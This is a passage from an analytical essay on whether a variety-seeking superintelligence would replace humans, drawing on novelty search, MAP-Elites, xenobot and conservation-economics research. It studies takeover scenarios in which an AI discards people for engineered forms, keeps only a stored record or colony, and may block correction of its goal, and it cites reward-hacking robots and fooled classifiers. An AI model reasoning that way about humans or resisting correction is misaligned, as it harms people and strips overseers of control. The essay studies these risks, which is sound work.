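The active population also keeps changing after it has covered the space. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on a maze, a robot arm and a simple mathematical problem. Long after the candidates had reached every part of the space they could, the algorithm was still replacing them quickly, and the new ones landed far from their parents. It returned to old areas when they had become relatively sparse, filled them and moved on.

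The movement depends on updating the record of earlier candidates used for scoring. In a further test, the researchers restarted the population with random candidates but froze that record. The offspring then covered much less of the space, and less evenly, than in runs where the record kept changing.

A novelty-seeking AI might return to something like people from time to time, but it would soon move on. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that this is why novelty search can do badly with fragile designs such as walking robots. A promising walker may not stay in the population long enough to produce enough good descendants. Much of what people value, such as a language or a friendship, also takes a long time to develop and is easily cut short.

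Lehman and Stanley limited novelty search's archive of past behaviors to 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and it still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. An AI with a limited archive could lose its record of humans and then count them as novel again. It might eventually reinvent them, but that wouldn't help the people it had already replaced.

### Who decides what counts as different

The descriptor limits how strange the results of novelty search can be, and somebody has to choose it. Paolo (2022) notes in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* that researchers usually design it by hand for the task. The maze robots spread out over the floor because Lehman and Stanley chose to record where each robot stopped. If they had recorded only which way each robot was facing at the end, robots could have covered the full range of recorded behaviours by turning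 on the spot.

Bowman and Grindrod doubt that novelty search is free of objectives, since someone has to decide which space to search, and why. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that novelty search replaces one objective, doing a task well, with another. An AI built on novelty search would look for novelty only in the space it was given. If its designers had given it a descriptor for melodies, it would look for new melodies, and people might seem to have nothing to fear from it.

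But a feature that the descriptor leaves out doesn't affect the score, so the search does nothing to protect it. The maze descriptor ignored the route, so a robot that scraped along every wall scored the same as one that steered down the middle. In the same way, a melody-seeking AI would lose no points for replacing a city with computers for composing.

Adding human traits to the descriptor doesn't protect people either. Suppose it records height, number of limbs and language. The people alive today would already be in the archive, and a creature 12 metres tall with nine limbs and its own language would be far from all of them.

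Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor matters by solving the hard maze with several other descriptors. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each run, instead of only at the end, made no significant difference. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. This made little difference until the grid was very coarse. With the worst grid, which had only 16 squares, the search still found the goal but took about three times as many trials as with the original descriptor.

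Novelty search did much worse when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, solving the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different parts of the maze could then count as the same. Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different behaviours as the same harms the search when it hides the steps that lead to new behaviours. A similar mistake with people could be much worse. An AI that described things only by weight and temperature would count a person and 70 kilograms of warm water as the same.

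Researchers have been letting machines make some of these decisions. Paolo's method learns a descriptor from what the robot's sensors observe, and the 2025 work on robot swarms also uses learned descriptors. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots, writes strategies that compete with each other. It then compares each strategy with its nearest neighbours in the archive to determine whether it is new.

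*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) runs searches on several tasks together. Each search has its own behaviour space but shares its discoveries, which can help the others. An AI that combined many searches this way wouldn't be confined to the features somebody chose for any one of them.

The designers' choice therefore limits a novelty-seeking AI less than it limited the maze robots, and a judge that decides for itself what is different may not be better for people. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that invents tasks for language models and, like Faldor and colleagues' system, uses a language model to filter out trivial variations. It is also meant to reject a physics problem that differs from an old one in setting but not in underlying principle. A judge that applied this standard to people might count two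 strangers as trivial variations of each other.

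## What quality-diversity algorithms put in each niche

Novelty search can find a good walking robot and then abandon it, because it selects only for novelty. Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different kinds of thing and keep the best example of each. An AI that wanted an interesting universe would more plausibly want a collection like that than boulders in new places.

### How MAP-Elites works

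The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with the example of designing robots. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight, which serve as the behaviour descriptor. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. Each cell is a niche, such as "tall and light", with room for one robot. The steps are:

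1. Generate some random robots, test them and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fastest.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
3. Test the copy to find its speed, height and weight.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, put the copy there. If the cell has an occupant, keep whichever of the two is faster and discard the other.
5. Go back to step 2.

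Researchers often rate the whole grid by adding up the performance of its occupants. *GAE* (2026), which describes a system for evolving scientific programs, writes this total as

QD = Σ f(c), summed over all filled cells

where f(c) is the performance of the occupant of cell *c*. The total goes up whenever a cell gains its first occupant or a better one, and it never goes down.

Suppose a grid holds a tall, light robot that runs at 1.2 metres per second and a short, light one that runs at 0.8. The algorithm then tests four new robots.

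| New robot | Its speed | Occupant's speed | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, light | 1.5 | 1.2 | takes the cell | 2.3 |
| Tall, heavy | 0.3 | – | fills an empty cell | 2.6 |
| Tall, light | 1.4 | 1.5 | rejected | 2.6 |
| Short, light | 0.8 | 0.8 | rejected | 2.6 |

MAP-Elites compares a robot only with others in its niche, so it adds the very slow second robot to the grid but rejects the third, which is faster than any robot the grid held at the start. Mouret and Clune took the idea from Lehman and Stanley, who pointed out in 2011 that racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers is a poor way to find the fastest of each.

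### A niche for a social, talking animal

This seems good for people. They would only have to be the best of their kind, not the most impressive thing in the universe. They wouldn't compete with cheetahs or chess programs, which would be in other cells.

But a distinct form keeps its place only while it is the best occupant of its niche. The tall, heavy robot got its place because the cell was empty, and it will lose it to any tall, heavy robot that reaches 0.4 metres per second. People may be in the same position. Nothing else on Earth talks as they do, so they have never had to compete with another talking animal for their niche.

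Each cell in the grid is for a combination of features, so none is reserved for humans. A cell for "social, talking animal" could also hold Alexander's lizard-people. If the features distinguish lizard-people from humans, each gets its own cell and neither can displace the other. Otherwise they compete for one cell, and whichever scores higher on the performance measure keeps it. If that measure were sentences spoken per calorie, humans would probably lose their cell to a smaller animal that talked a lot.

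An AI that only wanted to fill as many niches as possible would gain nothing by replacing one occupant with another. If it also wanted quality, it would have a reason to replace an occupant with a better one. The existing occupant keeps its niche in a tie, as the last row of the table shows, but that is little protection against an AI that can keep trying new designs.

Even if a human won a cell, that cell would hold only one person. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) that the user sets the resolution, which is how different two candidates must be to count as separate types. With six features and five values for each, the grid has 15,625 cells. At most 15,625 people could then stay, and only if they fell into every cell and beat every rival. The grid would need 15 five-value features to have more cells than there are people.

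Some quality-diversity algorithms use an archive without a grid. They admit a candidate if it is far enough from everything in the archive or performs better than its nearest neighbour. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that such an archive can erode, as better performers that are slightly closer to the rest replace unusual members. If people were the unusual members, an AI could replace them in small steps, each time with something a little more like its other creations.

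### Six-legged robots and a broken gripper

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. The features were the share of time each foot spent on the ground, with five possible values per foot, so the grid had 15,625 cells. The performance measure was walking speed. After simulating millions of gaits, the algorithm had filled about 13,000 cells.

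The researchers then damaged a real robot. It tried a gait that the map rated highly, measured its own speed, revised the ratings of similar gaits and tried again. It stopped when it found a gait that reached more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. With one or two damaged legs, this typically took about eight trials and just over a minute. The table compares the median speeds with those of a standard gait designed by hand.

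| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait from the map (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid with one cell for a robot that walked without any foot touching the ground. The researchers assumed that this cell would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

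Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Another team had used MAP-Elites to find suitable movements, and then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. MAP-Elites still found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open around it, and the arm could then carry the box almost anywhere. The team had expected the arm to do little more than push the box around.

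These cases support premise 3 of the replacement argument, because the searches found things that the experts who set them up had thought impossible. They also give reason to doubt that only a human could fill a particular niche.

Filling many niches can be a good way to find the single best design. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to detect whether there was an object on both sides of an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than a search that rewarded only correct answers, though the researchers called their data preliminary. Templier, Grillotti and colleagues (2024) report the opposite for a simulated two-legged walker in *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*. A search for speed alone beat MAP-Elites, which spread its effort over every niche, but the good walkers from the speed search all moved in much the same way.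 An AI that valued variety only as a route to better performance might therefore stop pursuing variety on some tasks.

A full grid can also be less varied than it looks. For example, the 13,000 gaits all belong to one robot body. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best occupants of different niches tend to share much of their underlying design, as high-performing species do. This weakens the assumption, used in the earlier example of 100 engineered forms, that an AI's creations would have nothing in common.

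### Things that fit the label

An image classifier assigns pictures to categories such as "starfish" or "baseball" and gives each answer a confidence score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gave MAP-Elites one niche for each of the 1,000 categories that a well-known classifier had learned. An image took over a niche if it got a higher confidence score for that category than the image already there.

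The results depended on how the algorithm built its images. When it changed pixels one by one, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images in 45 categories reached at least 99%. These looked like television static. When the algorithm used formulas that produce symmetrical and repeating patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Many individual images scored at least 99.99%, but people who didn't know the category couldn't tell what they were meant to show.

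The winning images had some features of their categories. The starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball had red stitching on a white background. An image needed only the features that set its category apart from the other 999, so the starfish image could leave out nearly everything else about a starfish. Repeating a feature often raised the score too, and removing some of the copies usually lowered it slightly.

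Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct this in a simpler classifier of handwritten digits by retraining it with the misleading images in a category of their own. The retrained classifier recognised those images, but the algorithm soon produced new ones that the classifier mistook for digits, and this continued over many rounds of retraining.

Classifiers have improved enormously since then, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't mistake static for a starfish. But it could define a niche by whatever distinguishes humans from everything else it had made. If that were language and jokes, the highest-scoring design might have plenty of both but no childhood or friends. The AI would still keep it for its score, as with Alexander's trillion fingers in vats.

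The same approach can also produce things that people value. A later system, the Innovation Engine, again used neural networks as judges to evolve images for many categories at once, and many of its images were recognisable. Lehman and colleagues report that its creators entered a selection of them in a competitive student art show at the University of Wyoming. The show accepted 35.5% of entries and gave awards to 21.3%, and the selection was in both groups.

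A performance measure can reward unintended designs even when it involves no classifier. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, scoring them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. Krcah later rewarded creatures for raising their lowest block as far off the ground as possible. Some of the winners had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over and swung their foot into the air instead of jumping.

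These creatures would also have qualified for a "fast walker" or "high jumper" cell in a MAP-Elites grid that used the same scores, though neither experiment used MAP-Elites. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. When Sims saw his creatures fall over, he changed the test to measure their speed only after they had settled. People could similarly correct a superintelligence's goal only if they noticed the problem before the AI replaced them and the AI allowed the change.

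### Frog cells in new bodies

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, built computer-evolved designs from living cells. The results are now known as xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. An evolutionary algorithm arranged two kinds of simulated block, one passive like skin and one that contracted like heart muscle, and scored each body by how far it moved in ten seconds. The researchers ran the algorithm 100 times from different random starting points, then discarded designs that stopped working under random noise or that they couldn't build.

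To make the chosen bodies, the researchers took stem cells from early frog embryos, separated them and let them clump together. They shaped each clump by hand with surgical forceps and a fine hot wire, and added cells that would become heart muscle. The finished organisms crawled around a dish for days or weeks without extra food, and could close their own cuts.

Six organisms built to one design moved in the direction that the simulation had predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, they travelled a much shorter distance, as the simulated version did, so the shape that the algorithm had selected was producing the movement. Kriegman and colleagues write that above the level of cells the organisms "bear little resemblance to existing organs or organisms".

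Frog cells can take a new form without genetic engineering. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes how the genome that normally produces a tadpole can also produce a xenobot, because frog skin cells in a different setting can organise themselves into a ball that moves on its own. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* also studies a working form that needed no added genes or chemical signals.

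The xenobots are a literal case of living matter turned into a form with no natural counterpart, but the algorithm that designed them rewarded distance travelled, not unusual forms. Kriegman and colleagues did add some pressure to keep different lineages in competition, because variety gave them more designs to choose from. The xenobots have no nervous system, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would outscore a frog, let alone a person, on variety or complexity.

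Building the designs was much harder than finding them. In the first round, the simulated bodies were completely off the ground for an average of 47% of each stride. The real ones never left the bottom of the dish, so the researchers had to change the simulation. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (Howison, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) describes this mismatch between simulation and reality as a common problem with soft robots, and says that testing designs physically instead is slow and expensive. A superintelligence might have far better simulations and automated workshops, but the evidence for premise 3 is still stronger on finding designs than on building them.

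### Searches that use AI models

Researchers increasingly use AI models for parts of these searches. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked for simulated worlds in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure how different two pictures were.

One search covered all 262,144 variants of a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. The researchers scored each variant by how different its pictures were from its earlier ones. Conway's original scored in the top 5%, which suggests that he chose well but that thousands of variants might do better. In Lenia, a related world with smooth shapes instead of squares, the researchers searched for patterns as unlike each other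 as possible. They found many forms nobody had seen before, which looked like cells and bacteria under a microscope.

The results looked less varied to Kumar and colleagues when they compared pictures pixel by pixel instead of using CLIP. A model trained on human images can therefore steer a search towards differences that people notice. Kumar and colleagues hope that such searches will eventually find worlds that develop from simple cells into "an artificial alien civilization", which would be a much more serious rival to humanity than anything in Lenia.

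In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) had a second model view each simulation and propose what it should turn into next. In one version, the average novelty score rose by 0.009 from the first round to the last, a modest gain when scores averaged 0.052. In another version, which also had to satisfy all the earlier proposals, the gain was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. In a run that began with "a flower", the model proposed "fragment" four times in a row. The model was small, and a larger one might have made more varied proposals.

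Searches for computer programs have gone much further. Older algorithms changed programs at random, but in current systems a language model reads a stored program, reasons about how it works and proposes a specific edit (*EvoMaestro*, 2026). *MadEvolve* (2026) traces this approach to FunSearch, which found new solutions to the cap set problem, an open problem in mathematics. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve entire codebases and uses MAP-Elites as a core component.

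Several recent systems still use niches. *RankEvolve* (2026) evolves programs for finding relevant documents and sorts the programs by length and by how much their code differs from the rest. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), AI agents write programs and run their own experiments, but a new program enters a niche only if the niche is empty or the new program beats the one already there. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves a coding agent's scaffold, the software around a language model that lets it act. *QD-Rec* (2026) lists similar systems for creative writing and for designing agents, and uses a language model to judge whether a candidate is new.

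An AI can thus already propose candidates, improve them and judge their novelty, which makes the search in premise 3 easier to imagine than it was in 2015. But these searches can make so many attempts because a computer can run and score a program quickly. Nobody has a quick test for whether one talking animal is better than another. An AI would need one, or a very good simulation, before it could search for a replacement for humans in this way.

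### How alike language models' answers are

An AI might struggle to invent forms more varied than humans if AI models all tended to have the same few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests. It reports results for 25 of them, each of which answered each of 100 requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

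The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a prompt for a metaphor about time. Most of the language models' answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look fairly similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer's team compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so we can't tell from their data whether the models are less varied than people.

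Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time example with 15 newer models and 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, but sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer comparisons also appeared. The effective number of metaphors, calculated as a Hill number of order 1, was 6.23. Much of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers with only one, the effective number was 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

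Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so the sameness partly reflects what a model produces by default. An archive favours different answers, since a repeat wouldn't count as new. Sameness is therefore an obstacle for premise 3, but not a very firm one. It would matter more if the AI's judge had the same blind spots as the model proposing the ideas, because the AI could then fill its niches with near-copies and count them as different.

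### Free copies and scarce matter

The robots and programs make premise 2 more plausible too, since searches often find designs that score higher than familiar ones on whatever measure is used. But none of the searches included a comparison with humans, and they ran under conditions that make replacement much easier than it would be in the world.

MAP-Elites alters a copy of a robot, so the original keeps its niche unless the copy beats it. The archive in *AgenticEvolve* records the source code of every program the agents submit, including failures, so anyone can rerun a program that has been beaten. A person who lost a niche to something better couldn't count on being brought back in this way.

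The limit of one occupant per niche is also a programmer's choice. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues mention a version that keeps two per niche. An AI with plenty of space might keep both humans and a better talking animal, and nothing in MAP-Elites shows that it would have to choose between them.

On the other hand, MAP-Elites gives every cell its own memory, so filling one niche never requires emptying another. That might not be true in the world. Suppose people score 60 in their niche and nothing can beat them, while the AI could fill two empty niches with things that score 40 each. In MAP-Elites all three could exist together, for a total of 140. But if the only matter available for the other two were the matter that people use, the AI would have to choose between 60 and 80. A maximiser would choose 80, even though people were the best in their niche. Premise 4 concerns whether the AI would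 face that choice, which none of these experiments tested.

The xenobots come closest to engineered structures replacing organisms, because their cells came from embryos that could have become tadpoles. But people decided to use the embryos. The algorithm scored designs only on how far they moved and never compared a xenobot with the frog the same cells might have produced.

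## Whether humans would add enough variety to be worth keeping

Premise 4 of the replacement argument compares humans with whatever else the AI could do with their resources, in a world that already contains many other things. The economist Martin Weitzman worked on a very similar problem in wildlife conservation. Budgets are small, so saving one species can mean losing another, and he wanted a rule for choosing that accounted for both diversity and cost.

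### Distance from the nearest relative

Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) introduced a measure that depends only on which types exist, not on how many members each has. To find the diversity V of a set S, one takes out a member i, notes its distance d from the closest member left behind, and adds the diversity of the remaining set:

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

"Max" means trying every member and keeping the largest total. The same step repeats on each smaller set until one type is left, which gets a fixed starting value.

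In *What to Preserve?* (1993), Weitzman applied this to the 15 species of crane, using distances based on their DNA. The black crowned and grey crowned cranes are 86 apart, while the sandhill crane is 384 from the black crowned and 392 from the grey crowned. With his starting value of 680, these three have a diversity of 1,158. Losing the black crowned crane would reduce that by 86, and losing the sandhill crane by 392. A type therefore adds roughly its distance from its nearest relative, and losing one of two identical types doesn't reduce diversity.

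Humans do better on this measure than on Leinster and Cobbold's in one respect, because adding a type never lowers V. An AI with room for everything would therefore have no reason to leave humans out, even if it had already built types very similar to them. But if humanity counts as one type, 80 people add as much to V as 8 billion.

The cranes also show that being rare or in danger doesn't make a type valuable. When Weitzman wrote, the only wild flock of whooping cranes had about 150 birds, and he put the species' risk of dying out in the wild within 50 years at 35%, compared with 1% for the sandhill crane. Yet a small improvement in the whooping crane's chances would have added less than half as much expected diversity as the same improvement for the sandhill crane. The whooping crane has four close relatives, at least one of which will very probably survive, while the sandhill crane has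 no close relatives. Weitzman found that a species' distance from its "closest secure relative" matters most. For humans, that relative would be the most human-like thing, possibly a computer file, that the AI was sure to keep anyway.

### Boarding the ark

Weitzman's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998) adds costs. Noah's ark is too small for every species, and boarding one improves its chance of survival. Noah ranks the species by

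R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

Here D is how distinctive the species is, U is its value apart from diversity, ΔP is how much boarding raises its chance of survival, and C is the cost of boarding it. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) illustrates U with the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats. Noah boards the species with the highest R first and works down the list until the ark is full.

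Weitzman also proved that the best policy is always "extreme", meaning that it gives some species the maximum available protection and the rest the minimum.

He pictured species as libraries, each with some unique books and some that other libraries also hold. In an invented example, humanity has 100 unique books. A colony of 8,000 people would preserve 90 of them, and a stored record of human bodies, brains and culture would preserve 60. For simplicity, whatever the AI protects survives and everything else disappears, so ΔP is 1. U is 0, because a maximiser of variety values nothing else. The colony takes 1 unit of resources, and keeping everyone takes a million.

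| What the AI keeps | Books saved | Cost | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| A colony of 8,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| A stored record | 60 | 0.01 | 6,000 |

The AI chooses the record first. The colony then adds only the 30 books that the record lacks, so its R falls from 90 to 30. If the AI can invent new forms that each add 50 books and take up 1 unit of space, it will build all of those before it keeps the colony. Once it has the colony, keeping the rest of humanity would add only 10 books and take up nearly a million units, so almost anything else the AI could think of would be a better use of that space.

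Even if the record were not certain to survive, the AI might do better by protecting it than by protecting people. Suppose the record has a 99% chance of surviving and the colony 1%, and the AI can raise either chance by one percentage point with the same resources. Protecting the record would save 0.59 of a book on average, because it holds 60 books that would probably be lost with it. Protecting the colony would save only 0.31. Marginal Revolution gives a similar example with two species and also concludes that the safer one should get the money.

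The figures for the books are guesses, and other guesses could favour people. If each of the 8 billion people had just one book that nobody else had, keeping everyone would save about 8,000 books per unit of cost, far more than the engineered forms would. Weitzman doesn't settle whether to measure diversity by individuals, species or whole ecosystems. But if differences between individuals count, small differences between the AI's own creations would count too, and scanning people would copy many of their books for much less than it costs to feed them.

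Noah's ranking also ignores the ways species affect each other. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, say that it therefore suits a gene bank or a zoo better than a living habitat. They extend the ranking to include these effects and show that this can reverse the order. For example, if one of two otherwise equal species eats the other, the prey should come first, because saving it helps both. If the two compete for land instead, the one that does less harm to the other should come first. People depend on wheat, bees and gut bacteria, so keeping people alive would keep some other life alive too. But people also take a lot of land from other species, and an AI that valued wildlife might count that against them.

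### Humans as a source of new patterns

People's best hope in Noah's ranking is U, because even an AI that cared only about variety could find them useful if they helped it discover or create more. They would have to be extremely useful, though. In the example, the rest of humanity would need to be worth about 50 million books to match the engineered forms.

The LessWrong post *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that people would be useful to almost any superintelligence, whatever its goal. Like Schmidhuber, the poster treats learning as compression. An AI that has found the patterns in the world can make better predictions and so pursue its goal better, which means it needs complicated things to learn from. A simulation only works out the consequences of what the AI already knows, so it teaches the AI nothing new about the world, whereas things outside the AI that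 it didn't simulate can contain patterns it has never encountered.

Most of the universe is empty space, and stars and gas planets are fairly simple. Life on Earth and human civilisation are the largest known source of unsimulated complexity, which the poster calls "the Potosí mine of pure complexity". Destroying it would be like destroying training data. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might one day have to fight a rival whose only goal was to make screwdrivers, and something it had learned from people might help it win. The poster concludes that once such an AI was safe from humans, it would leave Earth alone, spread through space and quietly watch.

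Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, is an unfortunate comparison because the Spanish Empire ran the silver mines there with forced labour. A mine also loses its value as the ore runs out, and people might likewise lose their value to an AI once it had learned what it could from them.

The first step of the argument is partly right. Knowledge helps with most goals, but it has to be worth the resources it takes. The paperclip maximiser could prepare for its rival by studying people, or it could use the same matter for more telescopes, computers and weapons. The poster says that people might be useful "however small the chance", but so might any of these alternatives, and the AI would have to compare the chances.

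The claim about simulations is too strong. Working out the consequences of known rules can be slow, surprising and valuable, as it is in chess. But the poster is right that an AI has to look at the bottom of a particular ocean, not simulate it, to find out what lives there.

### The odds against a happy society

A commenter accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI would want a source of new patterns, but asked how likely it was that "a low-impacted and flourishing society of happy humans" was the best source it could devise. The commenter suggested that the AI could instead force people to work in "the creativity salt mines", breed a more obedient but equally complex species, or build some carefully designed chaotic mechanism without living things.

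This is premise 4 again, and it shows that the poster's division of complexity into two kinds is incomplete. An AI can build a physical thing without simulating it first, then watch what happens. A new organism in a real ocean is as much outside the AI as a human is, and after a thousand generations its descendants may do things nobody designed.

The poster replied that interfering with people would contaminate the data, much as training a language model on another model's text does. The poster gave the example that GPT-4's writing would already bias GPT-5. The poster's main intuition was that people value learning about nature more than learning about computer game worlds.

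The reply works fairly well against the salt mines case, because the AI would mostly learn how people behave under its control. It works less well against the new species case. Contamination is only a problem if the AI wants to know what would have happened without its interference, as a biologist does when she avoids feeding the wild wolves she studies. An AI that wants as much variety as possible would have good reason to create new species, just as someone who wants to see as many kinds of dog as possible would breed them.

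The GPT-5 example also weakens the poster's case. If text from AI models is contamination, human culture was already contaminated before any superintelligence arrived, and becomes more so as people use AI more. The poster cites the protected Nicobar islanders as evidence that advanced societies come to value undisturbed complexity. By that standard, an AI should value those islanders most and devote far fewer resources to London or Lagos.

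An undisturbed sample can also be small. A well-run opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the country has 8 million inhabitants or 800 million. An AI would want to know far more than a pollster, but it would still learn less from each additional person once it had studied many.

### Whether an AI could predict people cheaply

The poster's argument also depends on people being hard to predict. If an AI could run an accurate model of humanity using little compute, it could learn from the model and use people's resources for something else.

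Predicting exactly what every person will do is probably infeasible. A missed train or a mutation in one cell can change the course of a person's life, and small differences like these grow over time. A simulation detailed enough to include them all would take vastly more power than the roughly 100 watts that a human body uses. Letting people live and observing them may use the least energy of any way to find out exactly what they will do.

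But an AI that wants patterns doesn't need to predict exactly what each person will do. A model could be wrong about which train someone will miss and still be right about how people behave when they miss trains. Which train they miss may be no more informative than static on a television. People would be useful only for patterns that the AI couldn't yet predict but could learn. There are surely many of those today, since economists can't reliably predict recessions and parents can't reliably predict what their children will do, but a superintelligence would have fewer left to find.

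An AI that destroyed its only sample of humans couldn't get it back. The poster has therefore given a reason for an AI to study people before disturbing them, and perhaps to keep some of them for a long time, but not to keep 8 billion people indefinitely.

### Letters to a future AI

Some people have addressed such arguments directly to the AI, hoping developers will include their letters in training data. An early example is Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), which gives several practical reasons for an AI not to exterminate humanity.

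The best-known argument for an AI to keep humans is *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* by Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023). They assume that the AI neither loves nor hates people, so they appeal to its interests. They argue that the AI will know much more later and might then discover a use for humans. Killing everyone and bringing them back could take more resources than leaving them alone. Most people would happily go on producing training data if they could live at least as well as they do today.

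One reader answered in the role of an AI that only wants to make squiggles. It would keep people while it was unsure whether they could help, but it would eventually work out the best strategy. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," the reader wrote, unless keeping humans really was better for squiggles. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants variety. Miller and colleagues also ask an AI determined to kill people to at least make sure it can bring them back. This means keeping a stored record of them, which Noah already ranks first.

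In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), James Miller, an economist and the letter's first author, put the chance of human survival at between 10% and 40%. He thought the best hope was that even an AI that didn't share human values might see a practical benefit in keeping people.

Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote the letter and added a plea for variety. He suggests that the AI might want to keep "a diversity of cognitive approaches", in case people handle information in a way that complements its own. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* makes the related case that people might notice blind spots the AI can't see in itself. The AI could reasonably want that help, but it could also build a mind that was better than a human at finding the AI's mistakes. To do so, it would have to know enough about its own weaknesses to design something that didn't share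 them, which may be hard.

Chakrabarti also argues for keeping a large population. A few people out of many billions may produce ideas or works of art quite unlike anything before them, and the rest provide the civilisation and the genes that make those few possible. If such people are one in a billion, a colony of 8,000 will almost certainly have none. This is a better argument against keeping only a small colony than anything in the LessWrong post, but it holds only if the AI can't produce such ideas itself or get them from far fewer people, for example by choosing who has children.

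Chakrabarti asks only for a deferral, perhaps for hundreds of years, and for an AI that consults people about what comes next.

### A two-billionth of the sunlight

Both letters add that keeping people would use very little of the energy available to the AI. Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Schmidhuber made the same comparison on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than "our little planet" and has plenty of material for building robots. An AI that could use that energy and material might not seem to need Earth.

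Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2024. He imagined a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and calculated that leaving a hole for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by one part in 2.2 billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would do it only if he wanted something the $77 would buy.

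Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the amount in Yudkowsky's example. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because Arnault chose causes he cared about, and a variety-maximising AI would care only about variety. It would devote a 2.2-billionth of its resources to people only if that added more variety than any other use of those resources.

The size of the solar system does help people in another way. Suppose the AI divides the Sun's output into 2.2 billion shares, each as large as Earth's, and uses them for its best projects. People only have to add more variety than the worst of these projects, since that is the one the AI would drop to make room for them. If the AI's ideas became much less original after the first billion, people might easily do that. If it ran out of new ideas before it had used all the sunlight, it would keep people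 under Weitzman's measure simply because they added some variety.

The AI seems unlikely to run out of ideas. A design with 300 yes-or-no choices has more versions than there are atoms in the visible universe, although many would be too similar to add much. If the AI already had the record and the colony, the last project on its list would be competing only with the few books missing from both. The AI also wouldn't have to give people a whole share. It could divide Earth's sunlight among thousands of smaller projects, and people might be one of them.

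### When a little kindness would be enough

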